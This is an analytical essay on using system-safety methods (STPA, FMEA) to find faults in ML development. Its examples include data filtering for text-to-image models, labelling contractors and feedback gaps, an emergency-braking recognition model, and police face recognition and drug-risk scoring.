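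The first requirement depends on information about the filtered data reaching the people who set the rules. In the later paper, Rismani and colleagues redraw the data-processing scope with individual roles and report that this feedback is missing. A responsible AI analyst sends safety requirements to a product manager, who passes them on to data scientists, but the data scientists send nothing back to the analyst. She may therefore believe that the dataset meets the requirements merely because she sent them. The researchers suggest that the company may need a procedure for approving data quality.

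The two faults make each other worse. If the requirements are late but the analyst sees the filtered data, she can still ask the data scientists to filter again before training ends. If she doesn't see the data either, a default filter that nobody chose can determine what the model learns. Tests of the finished model might reveal some of the consequences, such as harmful pictures. The developers could then add a filter for those pictures but still prepare the next dataset the same way.

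### New English words and the non-English filter

Using both methods, Rismani and colleagues found one fault that they present as new. A filter meant to remove non-English captions may also remove English captions that contain new words or words that only some groups use. The researchers note that new words often come from historically marginalized groups. If the filter discards these captions, the model cannot learn what the words refer to, and artists who use them in prompts will get poor results and may stop using the product.

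Language researchers already knew how such a fault could arise. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, matched tweets with census data on the neighbourhoods where people sent them. They picked out words that were at least twice as likely in language associated with African-American neighbourhoods as in other language, and did the same for white neighbourhoods. A dictionary of about 628,000 words lacked 79.1 per cent of the first group and 58.2 per cent of the second. Language-identification programs also performed worse on the African-American tweets. According to *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), one popular program classified two example messages in African-American English as Danish, with more than 99.9 per cent confidence.

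Other researchers have measured what filters remove from large collections of web text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examines a filter that discards documents containing words on a blocklist. The filter removed 42 per cent of documents in African-American English, 32 per cent in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2 per cent in white-aligned English. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues tested 16 filters, including some that identify languages, and found that most were more likely to keep text in the English associated with white Americans than text in African American Language.

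The exact percentages are uncertain because both studies used software by Blodgett and colleagues to identify the dialect of each document. Deas and colleagues asked native speakers to check a sample, and the speakers found features of African American Language in fewer than half of the documents that the software had assigned to it.

So the fault was known in text processing, though its application to text-to-image models may have been new in 2023. The hazard is plausible, but none of these studies measured what happens to new words in image captions or to the pictures a model generates from them. Testers who thought of the hazard could look for it by reading the discarded captions or putting recent slang into prompts, and the hazard analysis gave them a reason to do so.

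A filter that removes non-English data can also do harm when it works as intended. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) estimates that only about a third of the image-text pairs in a random web crawl are in English, yet English pairs form the majority in popular training datasets. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, found that restricting training data to English pairs disadvantages communities of lower socioeconomic status and weakens a model's understanding of different cultures. They studied models that match images with text instead of generating images, so the effect on text-to-image models may differ. They also found that developers can remedy this by training first on unfiltered global data and then on English data, without losing performance on popular benchmarks.

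STAMP describes this sort of hazard, in which a component meets its specification and still contributes to a loss. Yet Rismani and colleagues partly overlook it in their 2023 analysis. One published entry describes a new filter that removes non-English captions, and with them a large part of the data. They link the entry to low-quality pairs but not to a lack of diversity, although the discarded captions come from most of the world's languages. The later paper corrects this, warning that overly aggressive filters can reduce diversity and that the design of these filters may rely too much on English content.

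### Filters around the model

People usually access a text-to-image model through a product that contains other models. In the version Rismani and colleagues analysed, one classifier checks the prompt for adult content, the text-to-image model generates 16 images, and a second classifier checks the images before the user sees them.

The FMEA of these three functions identified 14 failure modes. For example, the prompt filter may work for English but miss Arabic written in Latin letters. It may also reject harmless prompts because their words often appear together in harmful ones. A filter based on one group's social norms may work badly for another group.

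The STPA of the same product covers three hazards: the image does not match the prompt, the system cannot generate an image, or the image is unsafe. The responsible ML team designs and adjusts both filters. The product team sets the model's parameters and limits what it can generate. Rismani and colleagues identified 16 unsafe control actions. In one, the responsible ML team keeps old thresholds for a new product. In another, the product team restricts the model so much that users cannot make the images they want.

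They trace one possible cause of badly chosen restrictions to missing feedback. The product team adjusts the model but does not see the results of the output filter, which the responsible ML team designed. If an adjustment causes the model to produce more images that the filter blocks, users wait and receive nothing. The responsible ML team might notice the blocked images but does not control the model, and the product team, which does, has no sign of a problem. This can happen even if neither the model nor the filter malfunctions. Testing the whole product with ordinary prompts would reveal the blocked images, but not why nobody had dealt with them.

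Not all real products have this gap. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a text-to-image product that checks prompts, rewrites them and checks the resulting images. When the output classifier detects a racy image, the system resubmits the prompt with an instruction that steers the model away from such images. OpenAI also studied more than 100,000 requests from an early trial and added safeguards against pictures of public figures as a result. The card does not specify which teams received this information, but it shows that results from the output side can reach both the model and the people who change it. The feedback is missing from the organization that Rismani and colleagues drew, and analysts would have to check whether any other organization also lacks it.

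### A filmmaker's storyboard

The last scope is an invented job in which a filmmaker uses a text-to-image product to make a storyboard, a series of pictures that shows a client how a planned video will look. Rismani and colleagues based the filmmaker's seven steps on what the artists had told them. They applied FMEA to three of the steps, in which the filmmaker enters prompts, the product generates images and the filmmaker selects some of them.

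The 11 failure modes include a filmmaker who cannot write prompts in their native language and one who selects an image that could harm the audience. The authors add that the second may not be a failure, because some art is meant to provoke. That depends on the artist's intention, which no test of the image can determine.

In the STPA, the client gives the filmmaker requirements, the filmmaker enters prompts into the product, and the finished video conveys a message to viewers. The hazards are that the filmmaker cannot make a video, that the video does not meet the client's requirements, or that it spreads false and harmful information. The nine unsafe control actions include the client giving vague or overly restrictive instructions and the filmmaker giving up after a few disappointing images.

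The method fits this scope less well. Rismani and colleagues treat the finished video as a controller because it contains a call to action. But a video has no beliefs about its viewers and cannot change in response to them, so an analyst cannot ask why it chose a wrong action. The filmmaker or the client would be a better choice of controller. The published table also links actions to a fourth hazard, although the paper defines only three for this scope.

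In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues keep the scope narrow because people can use a text-to-image product for an unlimited number of purposes, and a boundary around "use of the demo" is too vague to show which hazards anyone could control. With a single storyboard, the available controls are clear: the prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish. Choosing a context is a practical way around Dobbe's objection that a general-purpose model has none, but the analysts then have to repeat the work for other contexts. An analysis of a filmmaker's storyboard will not cover someone who uses the same product to make fake news photographs.

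### What STPA added to FMEA

| Scope | FMEA failure modes | STPA unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing | 22 | 22 |
| Integration | 14 | 16 |
| Use | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals are a coincidence and do not show that the methods are equally good. Analysts can split one fault into several entries or combine several faults into one. Rismani and colleagues also describe some of these lists as incomplete.

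With both methods, the lead author found filters that remove too much or too little, but found faults between teams only with STPA. These included requirements arriving late and the product team lacking information about the output filter.

The FMEA came close to the first of these. Rismani and colleagues publish three entries for the filter that should remove sensitive data, with scores for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D):

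| Failure | Cause | S × O × D | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody filters the sensitive data | No requirement to do so | 10 × 4 × 2 | 80 |
| The filter misses some sensitive data | Wrong thresholds | 9 × 7 × 5 | 315 |
| The filter also removes harmless data | Wrong thresholds | 8 × 7 × 2 | 112 |

The first entry names a missing requirement as the cause, but the analysis does not cover who should have sent the requirement or why they did not. The entry has the lowest risk priority number of the three because the model developers are supposed to check, before training, that someone has filtered the data. That check has a detection score of 2, meaning that it would probably catch the failure.

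An analyst using STPA would ask what the developers know when they do the check. If they have never received a requirement, they may not know which data count as sensitive, and the check may be nearly worthless. A detection score of 9 would then give the entry a risk priority number of 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 and move it from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

This comparison does not fully separate the methods from the material the lead author gave them. The FMEA of data processing started from a list of filtering steps, while the STPA started from a diagram that included two teams. If the FMEA had included "the responsible ML team sends its requirements" as a step, lateness would have been an obvious way for that step to fail. STPA required the analyst to draw the teams, which accounts for at least part of its advantage. The same person also did both analyses from the same notes, so ideas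 from one could easily have entered the other.

Rismani and colleagues recommend both methods, but for different people. A group that processes data can apply FMEA to its own work. STPA needs people who know how several teams and models fit together. It should also start earlier, because relations between the parts of a system are often harder to change than the parts themselves.

### Filter faults that developers found by testing

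The study does not compare its results with tests of a model, but OpenAI has published an account of how it found similar faults in the training data for DALL·E 2, the predecessor of DALL·E 3.

According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the developers built classifiers to remove violent and sexual images, and tuned them to discard many harmless images rather than miss harmful ones. To check the effect, they trained two versions of another image model, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the original data and one on the filtered data. The second model generated less explicit content. But when prompted with "a ceo", it produced almost only men, while the first model had produced more men than women.

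The developers suspected that images of women in the original data were more often sexualized, and that the classifiers might be biased as well. They counted words in the captions and found that the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14 per cent and of "man" by 6 per cent. To correct this, they trained another classifier to estimate whether an image came from the original or the filtered dataset, and gave each remaining image a weight in training:

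weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that an image comes from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Images that resemble the discarded ones therefore count for more. With these weights, the frequencies of both words were within about 1 per cent of their original values. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones, partly to reduce the bias against images of women.

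A filter that removes too much is one of the standard failure modes in the 2023 FMEA, and OpenAI found a consequential example without analysing its teams. It also measured the fault, which neither STPA nor FMEA can do. The developers compared two models that differed only in one stage of the process, which showed that the filter had contributed to the excess of men in the images. An ordinary model-level evaluation, testing only the filtered model, would have shown the excess but not the filter's contribution.

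The same account reports that an earlier model sometimes reproduced its training images, a hazard that someone working through the Parti steps could easily miss. The developers generated images for 50,000 prompts from the training data and found a few hundred copies, all of images with many near-duplicates in the dataset. They removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the data. When they repeated the test, they found no copies.

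The six steps that Rismani and colleagues took from the Parti data card do not include removing duplicates. An FMEA that goes through the steps one by one does not prompt the analyst to look for a missing one. In an STPA, the analyst could write that the product team does not remove duplicates, but would need to link this to a hazard. None of the three hazards for data processing is that the model may copy its training images.

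### How far the findings hold

Rismani and colleagues judged whether a finding was new by comparing it with published research and media reports. This works fairly well for filters, which many researchers study. It is a poor test for problems between teams because, as they point out, companies rarely publish them. For example, people who have worked on a product may already know that requirements can arrive late.

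The information the authors gathered had the same limitation, because the interviewer asked the developers not to share confidential information and to skip any question they could not answer without it. The authors filled the gaps with assumptions about what each team was responsible for, and they describe the diagrams as potential configurations. Feedback that is missing from these simplified diagrams may or may not be missing in a real company.

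No incident records support the list either. The authors note that it is hard to validate predictions of failures that have not happened, and they report no case in which an interviewee received filtering requirements too late. That possibility comes from STPA's list of ways an action can be unsafe, and an analyst who asks whether an instruction could arrive too late will nearly always answer yes. The client in the storyboard scope also sends requirements late. Such an entry becomes useful when someone finds out whether the failure happens and why, for example by comparing the dates of requirements with the date training began.

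Outsiders can check only part of the work. The paper lists all nine unsafe control actions for the storyboard and eight of the 16 for integration, but only two of the 22 for data processing. The appendix table that should list all 22 repeats the integration list instead. The later paper links two of the data-processing hazards to partly different losses than the earlier one does, which suggests that these links depend on the analysts' judgement.

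The paper's claim that unmodified safety methods can reveal social risks is well supported, but the result depends on which losses analysts choose to consider. STPA lets them choose any loss that matters to stakeholders, and this team chose loss of diversity and accessibility after discussing social harms with artists. Analysts who had listed only deaths, injuries and property damage would have had no reason to record most of these hazards.

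The list of losses also has gaps. The team recruited only artists who had used text-to-image models in their work, so it did not hear from those who refused to. The paper mentions artists' complaints that developers train models on their work, and their fears for their livelihoods, but neither consent nor income is among the six losses. The list also omits harm to a person who appears in a fake sexual image, though the paper discusses such images. It does include the reputation of artists, developers and companies, which the paper links to every hazard in all three scopes.

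The three scopes leave out collecting the source data, labelling it and evaluating the model. The people who do this work could cause or catch some of the faults above. For instance, an evaluator could try new slang in prompts and report the results to whoever selects the language filter.

Data processing has also changed since the study. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, which describes a later text-to-image model, lists removing AI-generated images and giving less weight to similar images. The developers also used Google's Gemini models to write captions for the training images. A model that writes captions would be another controller in the diagram, and new English words could be lost there too. Even if the language filter keeps a caption containing those words, a generated caption without them could replace it.

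## Data collection, labelling and training as linked control loops

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi et al., 2023) introduces DeepSTPA, a method that includes control loops for stages the analysis of text-to-image models left out, such as data collection and labelling. Qi and colleagues developed it after surveying 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine-learned parts.

The survey compares the papers by the attributes that concerned the analysts (such as safety), the systems they studied, the changes they made to STPA, the resulting variants, and the processes their control loops described. Qi and colleagues report that the analysts did not extend their control loops to the data-driven process that produces a learned part. The analysts also did not model the functions inside a network, so they could establish that a model had given a wrong answer without getting closer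 to the cause.

### From the brakes back to the data

Qi and colleagues tried DeepSTPA on an autonomous emergency braking system, which stops a car when the driver does not react to an obstacle, and compared the result with an ordinary STPA. In an invented accident that shows where the two methods differ, a car with such a system hits a person wheeling a bicycle across the road at dusk.

Both analyses start from the same unsafe control action: the braking system does not provide the brake command while a person is in the car's path. Both then reach the braking system's process model, which registers the road as clear because the recognition model found nobody in the camera image. An analyst who has drawn the recognition model as a single box can do little more than require it to detect people at dusk. That requirement is correct, but it doesn't tell the developers what to change. In DeepSTPA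 the recognition model is also the product of earlier control loops, and the analyst asks how the actions in those loops could have been unsafe. For this accident the answers might be:

| Stage | Unsafe control action | Feedback that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The data team stops recording before its cars have driven at dusk | A count of recordings by light level |
| Labelling | The data team issues a rule that does not cover people wheeling bicycles | Annotators' questions about such people |
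| Training | The training team stops when average accuracy levels off, while accuracy at dusk is still poor | Accuracy for each light level |
| Testing | The test team approves the model on images from the same daytime drives | Results from separate drives at dusk |

Each row names a team rather than a stage such as "labelling", because a stage is an activity and can't hold beliefs about the data or receive reports.

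An analyst who draws an ordinary STPA around the car cannot find these causes, because they lie outside the system boundary. But Leveson and Thomas already allow analysts to include an organization within that boundary, and Rismani and colleagues did so for text-to-image models without a new method. DeepSTPA's contribution here is to make development a standard part of the diagram, so the analyst does not have to think of including it. The extra analysis takes time. If each of the four stages has three control actions, and each action could be unsafe in four ways, the analyst has up to 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 more questions to consider before looking inside the network.

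### Is a network layer a controller?

DeepSTPA also divides the network itself. A neural network processes an image in a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another:

*h*ₖ = *f*(*W*ₖ*h*ₖ₋₁ + *b*ₖ)

Here *h*ₖ₋₁ is the output of the previous layer, *W*ₖ and *b*ₖ are numbers the network learned in training, and *f* is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. To trace a wrong answer to its root cause, Qi and colleagues model what the layers do.

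Drawing a network's layers can help when engineers know what a layer does. Many recognition networks shrink the image as they process it. If a network halves the width and height of a 640 × 640 image five times, the result is a 20 × 20 grid in which each cell represents 32 × 32 pixels. A distant person who is 10 pixels wide fills less than a third of a cell's width and may barely affect the grid's values. An analyst who has drawn the layers could notice this and require the network to use its earlier, finer grids as well.

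But such a layer is not a controller in STPA's sense, which requires feedback and a choice of actions. In an ordinary recognition network, a layer in use receives nothing back from the layers after it, and it has no alternatives, because the formula fixes its output for every input. Something does come back during training, when an algorithm works out how much each number in *W*ₖ contributed to the error *E* and adjusts it:

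new *W*ₖ = old *W*ₖ − η × ∂*E*/∂*W*ₖ

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The controller in this loop is the training algorithm, and the layer is the process that it controls. The engineers who chose the error measure and the data are controllers above the algorithm. Some language models come closer to having a layer that controls, because they contain a routing layer that selects which parts of the network will process each word. Even there, the routing layer gets no report during use on how well those parts did.

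A drawing of the network's layers is therefore more useful in the fourth step of STPA, where the analyst explains why a controller chose a wrong action, than in the control structure. It also depends on engineers knowing what each layer does, and often they don't. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners from nine organizations, more than half of them in the car industry, held between April and June 2026. One practitioner contrasted driving systems with separate modules for perception, planning and control with newer ones in which a single network does everything. Engineers can inspect the interfaces between modules, but the single network is "just a bunch of tensors" (arrays of numbers), and they have to find its faults by experiment. Labelling its layers with functions would take a lot of guesswork.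 The practitioners wanted to trace behaviour back through the model to the training data, and for that the control loops around development are more useful than boxes drawn inside the network.

### Damage that appears years later

The best-known evidence that feedback to data teams is weak in practice dates from mid-2020, when Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who were building AI for purposes such as cancer diagnosis, landslide detection and lending (*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, 2021). Of these, 23 worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa.

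The researchers, who worked at Google, introduced the term "data cascade" for a series of events in which a problem with data causes compounding harm later on. Ninety-two per cent of the interviewees had experienced at least one, and 45.3 per cent had experienced two or more in the same project. Sambasivan and colleagues grouped the cascades by cause:

| Cause | Interviewees affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
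| Contact with a changeable physical world | 54.7% | Bad weather shifts a traffic camera, and the model stops detecting violations |
| Too little knowledge of the field of application | 43.4% | A model for predicting poaching learns from data that omit most of the attacks |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | Field staff leave a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
| Poor documentation between organizations | 20.8% | Collaborators change a data format, and a robotics team loses four months of medical data |

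Cascades that began with the physical world took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after release. Until then, developers had no direct measure of the data's quality and relied on accuracy, which measures how well a model fits the dataset but not how well the dataset represents the world. In the poaching case, the developers learned what was missing only when patrollers disputed the predicted locations after the model was in use. People with the necessary knowledge had been there from the start, but the project gave them no way to apply it before release.

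Some data collectors also had little reason to prevent or report problems. A health worker in India told a start-up's founder that her salary stayed at 3,000 rupees a month however well she recorded data. In another Indian health project, doctors cut 25 to 30 per cent of recordings so short that the developers could not use them. One interviewee found that data improved after field partners received indicators of its quality while they were collecting it. An STPA analyst would look for this kind of repair, since it adds feedback during data collection.

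The percentages are based on what the interviewees remembered and on the researchers' judgement of what counted as a cascade. The researchers also found participants partly through professional networks and personal contacts. We therefore can't conclude that 92 per cent of AI projects suffer this kind of damage. But the interviews do show that people with years of experience, working where mistakes could hurt someone, often learned about data problems too late to fix them easily.

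### Models that check their own labels

By 2026 the problem persisted in a different form. Gopinath and colleagues found that data defects still spread through mature development organizations. Teams owned individual sources, models or checks, but nobody owned the chain connecting them, and a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct.

In one example that bears directly on emergency braking, a product owner who analyses data from a fleet of vehicles can study 10,000 crashes and still lack the most important ones, because the most violent impacts destroy the recording equipment that should provide the feedback. The product owner estimates that the missing tenth of crashes accounts for 95 per cent of fatal accidents.

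Teams have also begun to check labels with models. An engineer who works on road data told Gopinath and colleagues that people could not inspect every annotation, so the engineer's team trains an initial model on the labels, runs it over all the data and reworks the sequences with unusually high error. In classification, a common error measure is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the label. This kind of check can catch careless mistakes but miss errors that come from the labelling rules, as some invented numbers show. If an annotator carelessly marks a pedestrian as a lamp post, a model trained on thousands of correct labels might give that label a probability of 0.05. The error is then −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, which is high enough to stand out. But if the written rule tells annotators to ignore people who are partly hidden behind parked cars, the model learns to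 ignore them too. It might give the label "background" a probability of 0.98, for an error of about 0.02, so the image is not flagged for review.

The check therefore finds labels that depart from the rule but misses faults in the rule itself. Gopinath and colleagues call the arrangement circular, because the judging model repeats the faults in the labels it learned from. Their sample is small and weighted towards cars, but the reasoning applies to any team that uses a model this way.

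### The contractor in the middle

Annotators still draw boxes around pedestrians, but AI companies now also pay professionals to write questions, model answers and detailed criteria for judging a chatbot's work. Much of this work goes through intermediaries. SOMO, a Dutch research organization, counts almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI, and reports that developers rarely disclose whether they use one. Anthropic has disclosed that it does. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers publish about their methods, several "data work platforms" engage and manage the company's data workers.

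An intermediary can withhold the purpose of the work from the people who do it. A writer who goes by the name Katya described this in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). She joined several hundred people working for Mercor, a company that sells training data. They wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, ideal answers, and lists of what made an answer ideal, all of which then went to reviewers. Nobody told Katya what the project was for or whose model it would train; managers spoke only of "the client". The project stopped after two days, and a supervisor later announced that it was cancelled. In her account, which is only one person's, a controller asked for expert judgement but withheld the context that an expert would want.

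*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compares direct contact between IBM researchers and annotators with contact through a contractor. Two groups wrote difficult conversations for testing chatbots that answer from a collection of documents. Seven annotators inside IBM could message the researchers and meet them by video. Another 40 worked for an outside company and communicated with the researchers only through its representative. The researchers met the representative weekly and returned answers in batches, and the representative decided how to pass them on.

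The internal group's conversations were longer (7.6 questions on average against 4.2) and drew on more than twice as many different passages. Reviewers accepted 87 per cent of its conversations and 69 per cent of the external group's. The real gap was probably larger, because the outside company had already rejected 309 of its annotators' 800 conversations. If the ones IBM reviewed were typical, about 42 per cent of the external conversations (0.61 × 0.69) would have passed both checks.

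The indirect link does not fully explain this. IBM paid the internal annotators by the hour, while the external ones earned money only for accepted conversations and so had a reason to hurry. Most of the internal annotators had at least five years' experience, while most of the external annotators who answered a survey had less than three. The reviewers were internal annotators and may have preferred their own group's style.

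Another of the study's findings depends less on these differences. The researchers never received feedback from the external annotators on the tutorials meant to teach them the task. Many faults in the external conversations were ones the internal annotators had already raised in person. The researchers used the internal group's comments to correct the material for both groups, and could not have explained the faults without them.

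A labelling contractor can pass questions back to the people who write the guidelines. *SAM 3* (2025), which presents a Meta model that finds and outlines objects in images, describes this kind of feedback. The research team met its contractor every week, answered questions about ambiguous cases in a shared spreadsheet, kept a chat thread open and frequently added new cases to the guidelines. The contractor's quality team then gave individual annotators feedback, and repeated errors decreased.

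Other channels deal with how the contractor treats its workers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a public dataset of human judgements on chatbot answers, reports that annotators at one of its two contractors can reach a human representative and appeal against bad ratings. An appeal protects the annotator but may not change the instruction that caused the dispute.

Clients sometimes remove a channel for feedback from raters. TechTwisted's *Google Contractors Required to Rate Gemini AI Responses Beyond Their Expertise*, a repost of TechCrunch reporting, describes new guidelines for people who rated answers from Google's Gemini models through the contractor GlobalLogic. Raters had been able to skip questions that needed specialist knowledge, but the guidelines told them not to. A skipped question is crude feedback, but it shows that the rater could not judge the answer. Unless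 something such as a written note replaces it, a guess looks the same as an expert's rating.

Fear can also close a feedback channel, because people who worry about losing their work are less likely to question an instruction. A leader of a team of Google raters told Fortune (2025) that GlobalLogic had introduced a restrictive policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union's survey on pay and working conditions. That dispute was not about labelling instructions, but it could still make workers less willing to question them. Workers have started to build their own channels. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that workers in Kenya have formed a Data Labelers Association.

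Clients also need to know whether a person did the labelling. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that several contractors hired to help train OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI tools. The agencies that manage them audit staff for such shortcuts. If the audits miss some, the training team believes all the labels reflect human judgement when some came from another model.

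Outsiders can rarely tell which of these arrangements produced a dataset. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine reports of 2,667 annotation tasks in papers from leading language technology conferences between 2018 and 2025. The papers described how annotators were recruited for 90.4 per cent of the tasks, but mentioned annotator training for only 18.7 per cent and released the guidelines for 34.1 per cent. Reporting improved over the period, though more slowly after 2022. Annotators may have been trained even where a paper doesn't mention it, and academic papers may differ from companies' internal records. Still, readers usually can't see the guidelines, which makes it hard to check whether a poor rule caused a model's mistake.

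### Where an annotator's doubt gets lost

The emergency braking example can show how a question disappears. Suppose a carmaker, the client, splits its images between two contractors. Their annotators draw a box around every person and mark it "pedestrian" or "cyclist". The carmaker's training team uses the labels to train the recognition model. These messages pass between them:

| Direction | From | To | Message |
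|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Client | Contractor | The labelling rule, the number of images, the deadline and the price |
| Down | Contractor | Annotator | The rule, some examples, a target speed and the pay per image |
| Down | Client | Training team | The accuracy that the model has to reach |
| Return | Annotator | Contractor | Labels and questions |
| Return | Contractor | Client | Labels, the rate of agreement and some of the questions |
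| Return | Training team | Client | The model's test results |

The client also passes the finished labels to the training team. These record what the annotators chose, but not how sure they were.

An annotator now sees someone wheeling a bicycle, which the rule does not cover. This is a case of ambiguity, in which several labels could be correct because the instructions are not specific enough. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about ambiguity as well as annotators' errors. The annotator can ask which label to use, but the contractor pays her per image and the answer may take a day. If the software has no "unsure" button, she will probably pick a label and move on, and nobody else will learn that she was unsure.

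If she does ask, her supervisor may settle the matter by telling everyone to mark such people as cyclists. The annotators then agree with one another, so the contractor reports a high rate of agreement and has no reason to mention the question to the client. A supervisor at the other contractor answers the same question with "pedestrian", so the client receives contradictory labels even though both contractors report high agreement.

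The training team sees only the combined labels. If half of the people with bicycles are pedestrians and half are cyclists, the model may learn to give each label a probability of about 0.5. A braking system that requires 0.6 for either label before it acts will not brake. The unsafe control action is:

*The client does not provide a rule for people wheeling bicycles while two contractors are labelling them differently [hazard: the car keeps its speed towards a person in its path].*

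Testing the model on such people could reveal that it fails, provided that somebody thinks of the test and labels its images correctly. The annotator noticed the difficulty months earlier. To make use of that, the carmaker needs a requirement for the return link:

*A question about a labelling rule must reach someone who can change the rule, together with the images it concerns, before those images go into training.*

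The shared spreadsheet described in *SAM 3* does much of this. A client with thousands of annotators could not answer every question individually, so the contractor would have to group similar ones. The contractor would also have to pay annotators for the time they spend asking, or they would keep guessing.

For a braking system, the client should settle labelling questions with a single rule, but it is less clear that this is right when annotators judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), on training models with human ratings, distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgement from those who supply evidence of their own. Anthropic's researchers took the second approach in 2022, when they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Under that approach, a disagreement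 between annotators may be information about the question, and the training team needs to receive that information, which would be lost if the contractor reduced the labels to a majority vote.

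## Face recognition for police and drug-risk scores for doctors

Many models only advise a person, who then decides whether to arrest someone or refuse a prescription, whereas an emergency braking system acts on its model's output automatically. In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, Jatho and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School applied STPA to two of these advisory models. One helps police identify people in photographs, and the other scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. The researchers treated developers' decisions, such as which photographs to collect, as control actions and asked how each could harm a suspect or a patient. Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2022) had already described the drug-score analysis, which took them two weeks, in *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks*.

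The researchers had no access to a real drug-scoring system or to the police version of a face recognition system. They analysed "notional" systems that they pieced together from documents.

| | Drug-risk score | Face recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Five machine learning researchers, a sociologist, an STPA expert | Four machine learning researchers, an STPA expert |
| Sources | Operating manuals, pharmacy procedures, laws, training documents, research that rebuilt similar models | Patents, company descriptions, laws, government testimony, programming documentation |
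| Hazards | 11 | 21 |
| Unsafe control actions | 13 | 32 |

Four people worked on both analyses. Neither team, as listed, included a doctor, pharmacist or police officer. Jatho and colleagues considered both teams adequate, but they write that the experts on a team limit the results of STPA "much more so than a conventional safety analysis effort".

### Developers on one side, police on the other

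A police face recognition system compares a photograph of an unknown person, called the probe, with a database of known faces and returns the most similar ones. Jatho and colleagues cite testimony that one FBI division received 152,565 search requests between December 2017 and April 2019, almost 9,000 a month.

Their control structure has two sides, with the algorithm at the bottom. On one side are the people who operate the system, and on the other is the development team. The development team controls three processes, which are phases of its own work: problem framing and data decisions; modelling decisions; and deployment, observation and audit. Across these phases the team has 16 control actions. Four of them show how the analysis works:

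| Phase | Control action | How it can become unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Problem framing and data | Decide when to update the photo database | Without updates, faces age and new adults are missing. With updates, tampered photos can get in |
| Problem framing and data | Give more weight to trusted sources of photos | Without weights, photos from a less trusted source can displace better ones |
| Modelling | Recommend how many candidates to return, and the threshold for a match | Too low a setting misses the right person, and too high a setting produces false matches |
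| Deployment, observation and audit | Set the level at which a problem triggers an alert | Too low a level wears staff out with alarms, and too high a level means that nobody acts |

The database entry is the most useful of these because updating the database and not updating it are both hazardous. "Update the database" would therefore be a poor requirement. The developers need to specify how often they will update it and who will check the new photographs.

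The entry on thresholds needs correcting before anyone uses it, because it is right only if the threshold is the greatest difference allowed between two faces. Many systems set a minimum similarity instead, so a low threshold produces more false matches, and a developer who followed the entry literally could move the threshold the wrong way. The entry is right about the number of candidates, since a longer list contains more innocent people.

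All 32 unsafe control actions belong to the development team, because Jatho and colleagues chose to focus on that side of the diagram. The hazards include an investigator's misplaced confidence, poor training and a wrongful warrant, but none of the 32 actions covers what a detective or a judge might do wrong. The diagram also has only one development team, so it could not include the fault from the text-to-image analysis, in which one team sent its requirements to another too late.

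### From a missing measure to a wrongful arrest

One of the control actions is to "define social and ethical success metrics", which means deciding what counts as good performance once the effects on people matter. Jatho and colleagues link its omission to eight hazards, including wrongful warrants, misplaced confidence and unequal performance between demographic groups. Their loss scenario runs roughly as follows:

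1. The development team measures how accurate the system is, but not what happens when it points to an innocent person.
2. The results therefore reach the investigator without any warning about the system's weaknesses.
3. The investigator trusts a match more than it deserves.
4. A witness sees the photograph, does not realize that it shows somebody else, and confirms the match.
5. A judge issues a warrant, and the police arrest a person who only looks like the culprit.

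The witness provides little independent evidence, because the algorithm selected the photograph for its resemblance to the culprit and the witness is responding to the same resemblance. The two can easily make the same mistake, like the crack detector that misses the same hairline crack in all four photographs.

The published entry does not specify which metric the developers should have defined. Jatho and colleagues point out that a system with 99.9 per cent accuracy, used on each of New York City's roughly 5.4 million adults, would misidentify about 5,400 of them. Another of their hazards, that the culprit is not in the database at all, suggests a measure that would matter more to a detective. Suppose police run 1,000 searches, and the culprit is in the database in 600 of them. The system puts the culprit first in 99 per cent of those, or 594. In the other 400 searches, every candidate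 is innocent. If the system always returns somebody, the number of searches with an innocent person at the top is:

6 + 400 = 406

So about 41 per cent of the leading candidates are innocent, even though the developers can truthfully report 99 per cent accuracy for people in the database. A similarity threshold would remove some of the 406, but the closest lookalikes would remain. With this measure in mind, the unsafe control action becomes specific:

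*The development team does not provide the rate of false leads, including searches for people missing from the database, while police use the system to find suspects [hazard: an investigator trusts a match more than it deserves].*

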